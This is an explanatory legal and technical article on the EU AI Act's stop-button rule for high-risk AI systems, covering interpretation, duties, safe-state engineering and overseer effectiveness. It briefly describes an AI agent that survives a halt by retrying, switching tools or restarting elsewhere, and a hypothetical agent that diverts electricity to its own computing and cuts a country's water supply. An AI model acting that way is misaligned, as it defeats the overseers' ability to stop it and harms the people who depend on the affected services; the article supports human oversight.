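# The Stop-Button Requirement for High-Risk AI Systems in the EU AI Act (Article 14(4)(e))

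## What does the stop-button rule require, and who must comply?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Its stop-button rule, in paragraph 4(e), requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to intervene while it runs, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something equivalent. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

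The Act regulates AI according to its use. It bans some practices, leaves most software unregulated, and places its strictest rules for permitted uses on high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of CV-sorting software for recruitment. The second is through Annex I, which lists product-safety laws. AI that is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Stopping a surgical robot is very different from stopping CV-sorting software.

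Article 14 sets a general aim, that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and then lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the list as it stood on 27 July 2026:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output;
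- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or set its output aside;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it.

Points (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows. Only (d) and (e) give the overseer power to act.

### Reading point (e)

The introduction to the list in Article 14(4) requires that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, so point (e) requires only that they be able to stop the system. A provider that supplies a working stop function has complied even if nobody ever uses it, and an overseer who sees a system go wrong and does not stop it has not breached point (e). The introduction also qualifies all five abilities with the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

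The phrase "intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system or interrupt" is difficult because the "or" might allow a provider to offer some means of intervening but no full stop.

On a permissive reading, a provider could comply without a stop button, because "or" lets it choose between "intervene" and "interrupt". The maker of a CV sorter might let a recruiter change the ranking criteria or remove one applicant's file from the run, but supply no way to halt the whole process. The grammar gives this reading some support, since the button and the safe halt most naturally go with "interrupt", and a provider that chose "intervene" would have to supply neither. Article 14(3) also supports it by tying oversight measures to the risks, autonomy and context of the particular system.

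On a stricter reading, the overseer rather than the provider chooses between intervening in the system and interrupting it. Article 14(4) lists what a person must be able to do, and someone who can adjust a system but cannot halt it lacks one of the two powers. Point (d) similarly lets the overseer "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and it would be odd if a provider could make overriding impossible as long as people could still disregard the output. Article 14(2) also supports this reading. Oversight exists to prevent or minimise risks, especially those that remain despite the Act's other requirements, and a halt matters most when small corrections have failed.

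Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question authoritatively, but the stricter reading seems better because, under it, providers must explain why they left out a way to stop the system completely. A provider with a good reason can argue that a stop would not be "appropriate and proportionate" for its system. If it could rely on the word "or" instead, it could leave out the stop without giving a reason.

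The phrase "a similar procedure" means that a physical button is not required. A software command, a switch to manual control, or a set sequence of steps for cutting the system off from its tools could qualify, provided that the system halts in a "safe state", which the Act does not define. Point (e) does not address systems that work against their own stop function. The nearest text is in recital 73, a non-binding explanatory passage that mentions built-in constraints the system itself cannot override (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition of the Act).

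Point (e), which deals with the running system, can be confused with point (d), which deals with its outputs. A recruiter who invites a candidate for interview despite a low score is using (d), and the software goes on scoring everyone else. The recruiter would use (e) to halt the scoring if the software were marking down every applicant over fifty. The distinction is less clear for the surgical robot, because its output is movement and there may be no time to reject one movement before the next begins. Overseers depend more on (e) as systems act more and advise less.

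### Who has to do what

The Act divides the work between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The overseer is the individual the deployer assigns to human oversight. For the surgical robot, the manufacturer is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the overseer may be the surgeon.

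Article 14 sets requirements for the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, the provider must ensure that the system meets these and every other requirement in the same section of the Act, and must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build the oversight measure into the system, "when technically feasible", identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A manufacturer could therefore leave part of the stop to the hospital, for instance by prescribing that a trained person stand at the power cut-off during every operation, but it must work this out before the sale.

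The provider must also document the measure in both the technical file and the instructions for use. The technical file, which the authorities can inspect, must assess the oversight measures the system needs, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. It must also describe the tests the provider ran and any trade-offs it made between technical solutions to comply. A provider that decided against a full stop would have to justify that decision in the file. The instructions for use must set out the human oversight measures in a form that deployers can understand, under Article 13(3)(d) on the European Commission's *Article 13* page.

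The duties then pass to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer decides how to organise its staff to do this.

Article 26(5) comes closest in this chain to imposing a duty to stop. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) without undue delay. Suspension is an organisational decision and takes longer than pressing a stop button. For example, after a surgeon halts a robot mid-operation, the hospital takes it out of service until someone has found the fault.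 After a serious incident, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The sentence on incidents adds no separate duty to suspend, although a death will usually give the deployer enough reason to suspect a risk.

Fines for breaching the stop-button rule also come through Articles 16 and 26, since Article 99, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, does not list Article 14 by number. Providers who breach Article 16 and deployers who breach Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The lower figure applies to small, medium-sized and "small mid-cap" companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at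 most €300,000. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its public authorities can be fined. An employee who fails to press the button faces no fine under these provisions.

### Where the wording came from

The stop button appeared in two voluntary documents before the Act. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which included a trial checklist for developers. One question was whether they had ensured a stop button or procedure to abort an operation safely where needed. A follow-up was whether this would abort the process entirely, abort it in part, or hand control to a human. The group kept the stop-button question in its revised checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* of July 2020.

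The Commission turned the question into a draft legal requirement in its proposal of April 2021. Point (e) already included the "stop" button and the "similar procedure", but it left out the experts' idea of aborting safely. The European Parliament restored that idea in the negotiating position it adopted in June 2023, which added that the procedure must allow the system to come to a halt in a safe state. In the same sentence, Parliament made an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks, or would harm the system's performance, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art.

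In the final text of 2024, the negotiators kept Parliament's safe state but dropped its exception for stops that would increase risk or reduce performance. Losing the risk part changes little, because a stop that increases danger hardly produces a safe state. The performance part matters more, because without it a provider cannot use (e) to excuse itself when stopping would make the system work less well. It has to rely on the general qualifier, which had changed from "as appropriate to the circumstances" in the 2021 proposal to "as appropriate and proportionate".

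Point (e) has not changed since 2024. Its wording in the 2024 article, which Spain's AI supervision agency reprints in its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025), matches the consolidated version of 27 July 2026.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026, did change when the rule applies and to which products. Under the original timetable the duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain the postponement by the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities. The standards are still mostly missing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it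 covers quality management. (A harmonised standard is one that, once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance.)

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before then can keep selling identical units without adding a stop function. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

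The largest change in scope concerns machinery. Lawmakers moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to Section B products. Article 14 is not among them, so the maker of an AI-controlled factory robot will have to follow the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. AI in machinery should therefore still become subject to a stop rule, though the Commission will choose its wording.

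The requirements could change less for products that stay in Section A, such as medical devices. In Osborne Clarke's text, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The lawmakers also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Under the recitals, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not fulfil a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

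### General-purpose systems and agents

The Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used in the EU. It does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, or testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

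It is harder to tell whether the rule covers a system with no single purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, falls under a separate chapter of the Act, and Article 14 applies only once somebody has built a high-risk *system* from it. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines through its instructions, marketing and technical documents. In May 2026 the European Commission published its view of how this works for broad products in the non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk. Forbidding recruitment use in the terms of service will not help a provider whose advertising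 shows the product screening job applicants.

Responsibility for the stop function can also pass to a company further down the supply chain. Under Article 25(1), a company becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. For example, an employer becomes a provider if it uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants when the assistant's maker had credibly ruled out that use. The employer must then supply the stop function itself, even though the system's inner workings belong to another company.

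The Act covers agentic AI systems, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as software accounts and with little human involvement, although the general principles in the European Commission's draft contain no special rule for them. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and the Omnibus added "Agentic AI" to the list of technologies by which the bodies that assess high-risk systems must declare their competence. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. An agent that decides on loan applications is high-risk because credit scoring is a listed use. An agent that runs for days inside a company's computer network, writing and deploying code, may not be high-risk, even if it is hard to stop.

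## What counts as a safe stop, and can every system have one?

The AI Act requires a halted system to be in a "safe state" and leaves the provider to work out what that means. Machine builders have faced the same question for much longer, and two of their standards answer much of it. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, such as the red button on a factory machine or an escalator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies halt dangerous machines, quotes two of the standard's requirements: a single human action must trigger the stop, and the stop "shall override all other functions".

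The second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

A small fan can take a category 0 stop because it coasts to a halt when the power is cut. A heavy spindle may stop sooner with a category 1 stop, in which the motor brakes it before the power is cut. A robot arm that would drop its part without power needs a category 2 stop.

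The categories exist because an abrupt stop can do harm. Some escalators have a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which takes up to 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), while the emergency stop acts immediately and can injure riders. Chemical plants are harder to stop safely. As Perez explains, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and a sudden halt may set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. An automatic system of sensors, logic and valves backs them up by taking the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers choose that state, and the route to it, before the plant runs.

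Vehicle engineers have a similar concept, which the standard SAE J3016 calls a "minimal risk condition". A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane, for example, is not safe. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems continuously compliant, describes the concept as weighing the risk of continuing against the risk of stopping. In *ARC-2*'s own stop procedure, the system first slows down and reduces its autonomy. It then continues its current action to a safe intermediate point, for instance by setting down a load or returning a patient to a supported position, and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so in time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop. Category 0 stops are for breaches of hard safety limits.

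A staged stop depends on the system working well enough to shut itself down, but people usually stop a system because something has gone wrong with it. A provider that builds a staged stop also needs a cruder one as a backup.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), first published in German in July 2021, was an early German attempt to turn this kind of thinking into an assessment method for AI. It has a chapter on "autonomy and control", separate from the one on safety and security, which covers functional safety. For each risk, the assessor sets objectives and criteria, then looks for measures in the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and day-to-day operation. This suits a stop function, which usually belongs in the last two. The guideline also states that requirements depend on what the system is used for, and contrasts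 software that analyses job applications with image recognition that inspects car bodies.

### Three worked examples

**A CV-ranking tool.** In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe a typical pipeline that they studied with a bank. The software extracts information from each CV and job description, converts it into numbers, scores each candidate against the job and produces a ranked shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision.

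Stopping this tool means ending the scoring run, and no one gets hurt if it ends abruptly, but the partial result can be misleading. If 400 people apply and a recruiter halts the run after 250, the tool may display a shortlist drawn only from those 250, and the other 150 lose their chance without anybody rejecting them. For a safe stop, the tool would therefore need to mark the list as incomplete and either send the unread applications to a person or hold them until it is working again. The closing date may also have to move.

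If the recruiter stopped the run because the tool was marking down older applicants, the 250 scores it had already produced have the same fault. They stay in the applicant database until somebody removes them, and stopping the run does not undo any rejection emails already sent.

**A controller in a water network.** Software that adjusts pumps and valves to keep the pressure within safe limits is high-risk if it serves as a safety component of the water supply. The stop has to end the software's control of the equipment while the equipment keeps running, so category 2 is the nearest model. Freezing the last command is safe for a reservoir that is full and steady, but a tank that was filling when the stop came will overflow. The safe state is more likely to be a handover to control-room staff or to a simple fallback program with fixed limits. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which examines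 AI in critical infrastructure, accepts greater autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. Meeting that last condition is expensive because the operator must keep staff who can still run the network by hand.

Stopping an AI system does not repair the physical damage it has already caused. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent diverts electricity to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Operators succeed in halting the agent, but the plants need days to recover, and households and hospitals are left waiting for water. The agent is hypothetical, but the dependence on desalination is real. In early September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

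Automatic safety layers help, but they are also software. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that were meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

**An agent that handles recruitment or benefits.** *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment agent that screens and ranks candidates, conducts first interviews by chat, books further interviews and drafts the emails that reject people or move them forward. The agent connects to the applicant database, a calendar, an email service and the internal staff records. A stop has to deal with all of these. If the stop comes between two steps, the agent may have cancelled an interview without telling the candidate.

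For an agent, a safe state means at least that it starts no new action, nothing remains queued to go out later, and someone has a list of the tasks that were under way. Stopping the agent can't undo emails that people have already read or interviews they have already attended.

Stopping a system that handles benefits can itself cause harm by leaving families waiting for money. AESIA, the Spanish supervision agency, says in its guide that every system needs a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy. It also mentions a business continuity plan for restoring the process. For a benefits office, that plan is part of the safe state, because staff must be able to take over open cases before payments fall due. In AESIA's example, an official approves each amount the system proposes, so a stop leaves little more than unapproved proposals. An agent that made the payments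 itself would leave staff to sort out paid, unpaid and half-processed cases.

### How much happens before the stop

A safe stop depends on the speed of the system as well as the design of the button. If a hypothetical agent performs one action every 2 seconds and its overseer needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and react, the agent completes 15 more actions before it stops. If those actions are rejection emails, 15 more people receive one. Ten copies of the agent running in parallel would send 150.

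A provider can reduce this number without a faster overseer. It could slow the agent to one action every 30 seconds, which leaves about one further action per copy. Or it could let the agent work at full speed but hold every outgoing email for slightly more than 30 seconds, so that the stop keeps even the first wrong one from being sent. A delay of half a minute hardly matters to a recruiter, but a pressure controller that has to respond within a second can't wait that long, so its first response to a fault has to be automatic.

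### Six places to stop an agent

An agent also has no single thing for a button to switch off. It has at least two parts, which usually run on different companies' servers. The language model produces text, such as a request to send an email, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. Perez stresses this division because the program is conventional software, which people can stop by revoking its password, closing its account or cutting its connection. He identifies six places where people can halt a running agent.

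| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| The model's generation of new output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry, switch tools or find another route |
| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
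| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests to its tools already issued |
| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Systems on existing chips keep running, since export controls govern only who acquires them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Outside effects remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

An employer might try to stop its recruitment agent by revoking the agent's access to email. The agent can no longer send messages, but it goes on changing candidates' records in the database. The employer then shuts down the agent's server, which stops the agent, but the email service still sends a batch of invitations it had already received. The model's provider could have refused the agent's requests from the start, but it cannot see the employer's queue and could not have cancelled the invitations either.

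For such a system, the "similar procedure" in point (e) is the more realistic option. One command could block all outgoing actions, cancel whatever is in the queue, save the logs and then end the program. The model, which may be serving thousands of other customers, need not stop. The order matters because cutting the power first could destroy the record of what the agent had done. Perez also points out that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which sites people stopped and what they preserved at each step. None of the laws he surveyed covers this.

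The stop command should also run outside the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a case study by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, which recommends putting kill switches on a separate control layer that the agent cannot tamper with. This separation is useful even if the agent would not interfere, because a frozen program cannot process an instruction to stop.

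Contracts can close some of the remaining gaps. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Perez notes that the provision does not specify what they owe one another when the system must stop. A provider could still add these duties to the contract, for example by requiring the model's supplier to block a particular account within a minute of a request.

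### What do the qualifiers excuse?

Article 14 contains two phrases that a provider might use to avoid this work. The first, "when technically feasible", limits only the measures that the provider builds into the system (Article 14(3)(a)). It gives no general permission to leave out a stop. A provider that cannot build one in still has to find one that the deployer can operate, such as disconnecting the system from the equipment it controls.

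The second phrase, "as appropriate and proportionate", could excuse more. The argument for it is that the duty would be unworkable without it, because the same sentence has to cover CV software, water controllers and insulin pumps. A CV tool does not need a hardwired switch with a backup circuit, and a patient could be in danger if a pump simply stopped delivering insulin. The qualifier lets the provider of each system choose a stop that suits the hazard.

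The objection to letting providers omit a stop button is that they would be judging their own products, and that the argument for omission gets stronger as the system gets faster. If an agent can do its damage in two seconds, its provider can say that no human would react in time, so a button would achieve nothing and requiring one would be disproportionate. By that logic, the systems that most need a stop would be the most likely to lack one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a general framework for human oversight, lists among its open questions what should happen when effective oversight is impossible or infeasible.

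The Act's other provisions considerably weaken the argument for omitting the stop button. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy, so greater autonomy calls for more oversight. Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and a dangerous system that nobody can stop is unlikely to meet that test. Even when a stop button comes too late to prevent the first wrong action, it can still prevent later ones.

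The qualifiers can thus easily justify an unusual kind of stop, but they rarely justify having none. The best candidate for an exemption is software that scores one application in a second and then waits for the next. The scoring finishes before anyone could intervene, so the main safeguard is the power to disregard the output under point (d). Even then, the deployer needs a way to switch the tool off before the next application arrives. Nearly every system can therefore have some kind of stop, though for many of them an immediate stop would not be a safe one.

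### The draft standard

A harmonised standard that settled these points would leave providers less to argue about, and one is in preparation. According to the Spanish guide of December 2025, human oversight was to share a standard with logging and transparency, but it now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. The standard will have no legal effect until it is finished and the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Nannini and colleagues report that the European standards organisations were aiming to complete the delayed AI standards in the last quarter of 2026 and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote.

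The table of contents that DIN has released shows that the drafters took up the right problems. Clause 5.2.2 is headed "Reaction timeframe", where a calculation like the one above would belong, and Clause 5.2.4 is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Clause 5.7.5, "Safe state transition", follows clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, so the drafters treat the halt as a separate function. Continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the event also have their own headings.

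Much will depend on how strict clause 5.2.4 is. It could require a provider to slow the system down or add automatic limits when people cannot intervene in time, or it could let the provider record the reason without doing more. The clause on safe states is unlikely to define one for any particular system, because it is little more than a page long at most and the scope note in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, describes the standard as not specific to any sector. The operator of a water network, for example, will still need its own engineers to decide what counts as a safe halt.

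### Who checks the stop before sale?

The provider itself assesses most systems on the Annex III list. Article 43 sets the procedure for this conformity assessment, and Punzi and colleagues regard the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, which include human oversight, as its core. Systems for recruitment, benefits, credit scoring and critical infrastructure all follow "internal control", in which the provider examines its own technical file, confirms that the system meets the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. No outside body takes part, even for the water controller.

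The provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards (or official common specifications) that cover the requirements in full. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The standard on human oversight is unfinished, so for now these providers need a notified body unless common specifications fill the gap. AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, goes through the assessment that the product law already requires, which then includes a check of the stop function.

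Punzi and colleagues worry that providers who build on another company's closed model cannot get the technical information they need to show compliance. A stop function is easier to check than most requirements because the tester does not have to look inside the model. The provider can press the button while the system is busy, measure the time until its last external action, inspect the half-finished records and check whether anything restarts. A notified body could repeat the test in an afternoon, but under internal control, where no notified body is involved, the customer may be the first outsider to try the button.

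## Who may stop the system, and will they do it in time?

Article 14 requires a stop function but does not specify who may order a stop, what evidence justifies one, or when the system may run again. Perez regards these gaps as the rule's main weakness. He asks four questions about any stopping mechanism, from railway brakes to AI agents: what people can interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. All four are easy to answer for an escalator but not for a CV-ranking tool.

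| Question | Escalator | CV-ranking tool under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What can people interrupt? | The moving steps, at once | The scoring run, by a method the provider chooses |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | The overseer, with whatever authority is "necessary" |
| What evidence is enough? | A visible danger | No threshold for the button; "reason to consider" a risk for suspending use |
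| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Mainly the provider's and the employer's; a rejected applicant can complain to an authority |

Suppose the recruiter overseeing the tool notices that it has put nobody over fifty on a shortlist. She can press the stop button, but the Act gives her no guidance on whether one odd shortlist is enough evidence or whether she should ask her manager first. If she does stop the tool, the Act does not specify who can restart it or what they must check beforehand.

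### Who decides that the risk is serious enough?

The deployer's duty to suspend use under Article 26(5) comes closest to a threshold for stopping the system. Perez calls its trigger self-judging because the company bound by the duty also decides whether it applies. An employer in the middle of a recruitment round has an obvious motive to treat a bad shortlist as a one-off. The employer also depends on the provider for information, since the provider writes the monitoring instructions and the employer cannot inspect the model. Airlines rely on their aircraft's manufacturer too, but they have maintenance engineers and flight-data analysts who can challenge it.

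Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, warned against trusting providers too much to secure the means of oversight. She analysed the Commission's original proposal, but the final Act still leaves the provider to identify the oversight measures.

"Self-judging" is slightly too strong a label, because the duty applies if the deployer had reason to suspect a risk, even if it chose not to suspect one. An authority could later fine the employer for ignoring plain evidence. The prospect of a fine may make employers more careful, but the fine itself comes too late for applicants the tool has already rejected.

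### What can a public authority do?

Public authorities can act against a system, but they cannot operate its built-in stop. When a market surveillance authority finds that a risky system breaches the Act, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does not, the authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system. A recall can apply to a system that is already running, because the Act's definition of recall includes disabling the system's use. Article 82 also lets authorities demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

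A recall reaches further than a deployer's suspension. If one hospital suspends a faulty surgical robot, other hospitals can keep using the same model until the provider or an authority acts. But recalls are slow. A provider has up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The authority has no deadline for its evaluation. The company may then have up to 15 working days to fix the problem, so the fixed periods alone can add up to about five weeks.

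Perez suggests modest changes. Deployers must currently report a serious incident to the provider first, and he would have them tell the authority at the same time. He would also require the authority to respond to credible evidence from a deployer with a reasoned decision within a set period.

### Is this Article 14's job?

A good reply to the criticism is that Article 14 is a product-design rule. The European Commission's summary of the article describes it as a duty to design systems to allow oversight. A rule on car brakes does not tell drivers when to brake, and other parts of the Act deal with the people and institutions around the product. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, divides the Act's approach into duties for providers, duties for deployers, and the powers of supervisory authorities. A single rule on who may stop a system,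 and how quickly, would also work badly. A surgeon has to be able to act alone and stop a robot within a second, while halting a city's benefits system may need a director who can find staff to take over the cases.

The reply works fairly well for authority, since Article 26 requires deployers to give their overseers the authority they need. It works less well for evidence. It fails for restarting, because an employer that suspends a tool can resume using it the next day without changing anything, provided it can say that it no longer has reason to suspect a risk.

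Restarting can take as much care as stopping. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, after training a filter that blocked the method. Perez notes that no statute required those steps.

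Deployers can fill these gaps with their own procedures. California's rules for petroleum refineries, for example, allow any employee to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard and allow the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. An employer could similarly let any recruiter flag a suspicious shortlist, let the overseer stop the tool based on that flag, and name the person who must approve a restart. But the Act does not require such a procedure, and a careless employer will not write one.

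### What other countries' rules add

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Only three of those provide for halting a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one.

EU providers must supply a stop function, but no official can order anyone to use it. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has roughly the opposite gap. The head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an official may request a shutdown that the developer never made possible.

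Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require suspension when necessary. For older systems still within a transition period, the authority can also act without waiting for an incident if it finds that they risk causing serious harm.

In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI developers to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after an incident of a kind the bill defines. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. In early October 2026 the bill was before a House subcommittee.

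All three would give a public body power over a running system, which the EU rule does not do. None of them sets conditions for restarting a stopped system.

### Will the overseer press the button?

Without such a public power, the EU's built-in stop depends on an overseer noticing a problem and acting on it. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, analyses Article 14 in a chapter of a 2026 commentary on the Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she groups the requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system, and their working environment. She cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. In a related podcast, she says civil servants are set up for failure when they are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or time to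 influence them.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button provides this only if it works.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it. A recruiter who reads CVs one at a time may never notice that the tool is marking down older applicants.
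- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly has a reason to let the tool run.

The stop-button rule directly guarantees overseers only causal power, the ability to affect what the system does. Laux (2023) warns in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives.

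A system's ordinary users may be poorly placed to decide when to stop it. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines the possibility that courts will ask judges to oversee the decision-support systems they use, reviewing each output as it arrives. This works for overriding a bad output, but the case for halting a system usually rests on a pattern across many decisions, which a judge who sees only her own cases may miss.

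Experiments show how easily people defer to a machine. Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised crossover study, in which each participant works under every condition being compared. They had 40 clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance, not 45.5% of all their diagnoses. The experiment measured over-reliance on bad advice, which point (b) addresses, and did not test whether anyone would halt a system.

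Aviation provides a closer comparison. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around when their approach is unstable. They do so in only about 3% of such approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites, even though they have working controls, training and an explicit rule. Most landings from unstable approaches probably end well, which makes the rule easy to ignore.

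People can also fail to use even a simple stop button. In February 2026 a man's shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to prove that the campaign worked, but reminders are cheap enough for any deployer to try.

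According to Perez's summary, Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms found that the policies legitimize algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform. When the check fails, the blame can fall on the overseer, whom some scholars call a "liability sponge". Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence more mixed, pointing to studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors. Overseers can also err by overriding a system that is right, so a deployer that simply urged its staff to intervene more often could end up with needless stops.

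### Can anyone test the overseer?

Testing whether someone will press a stop button at the right moment is much harder than testing whether the button works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches, one of which is a checklist. An auditor would use it to confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. This is cheap, but a company could satisfy the whole checklist and still have an overseer who never intervenes.

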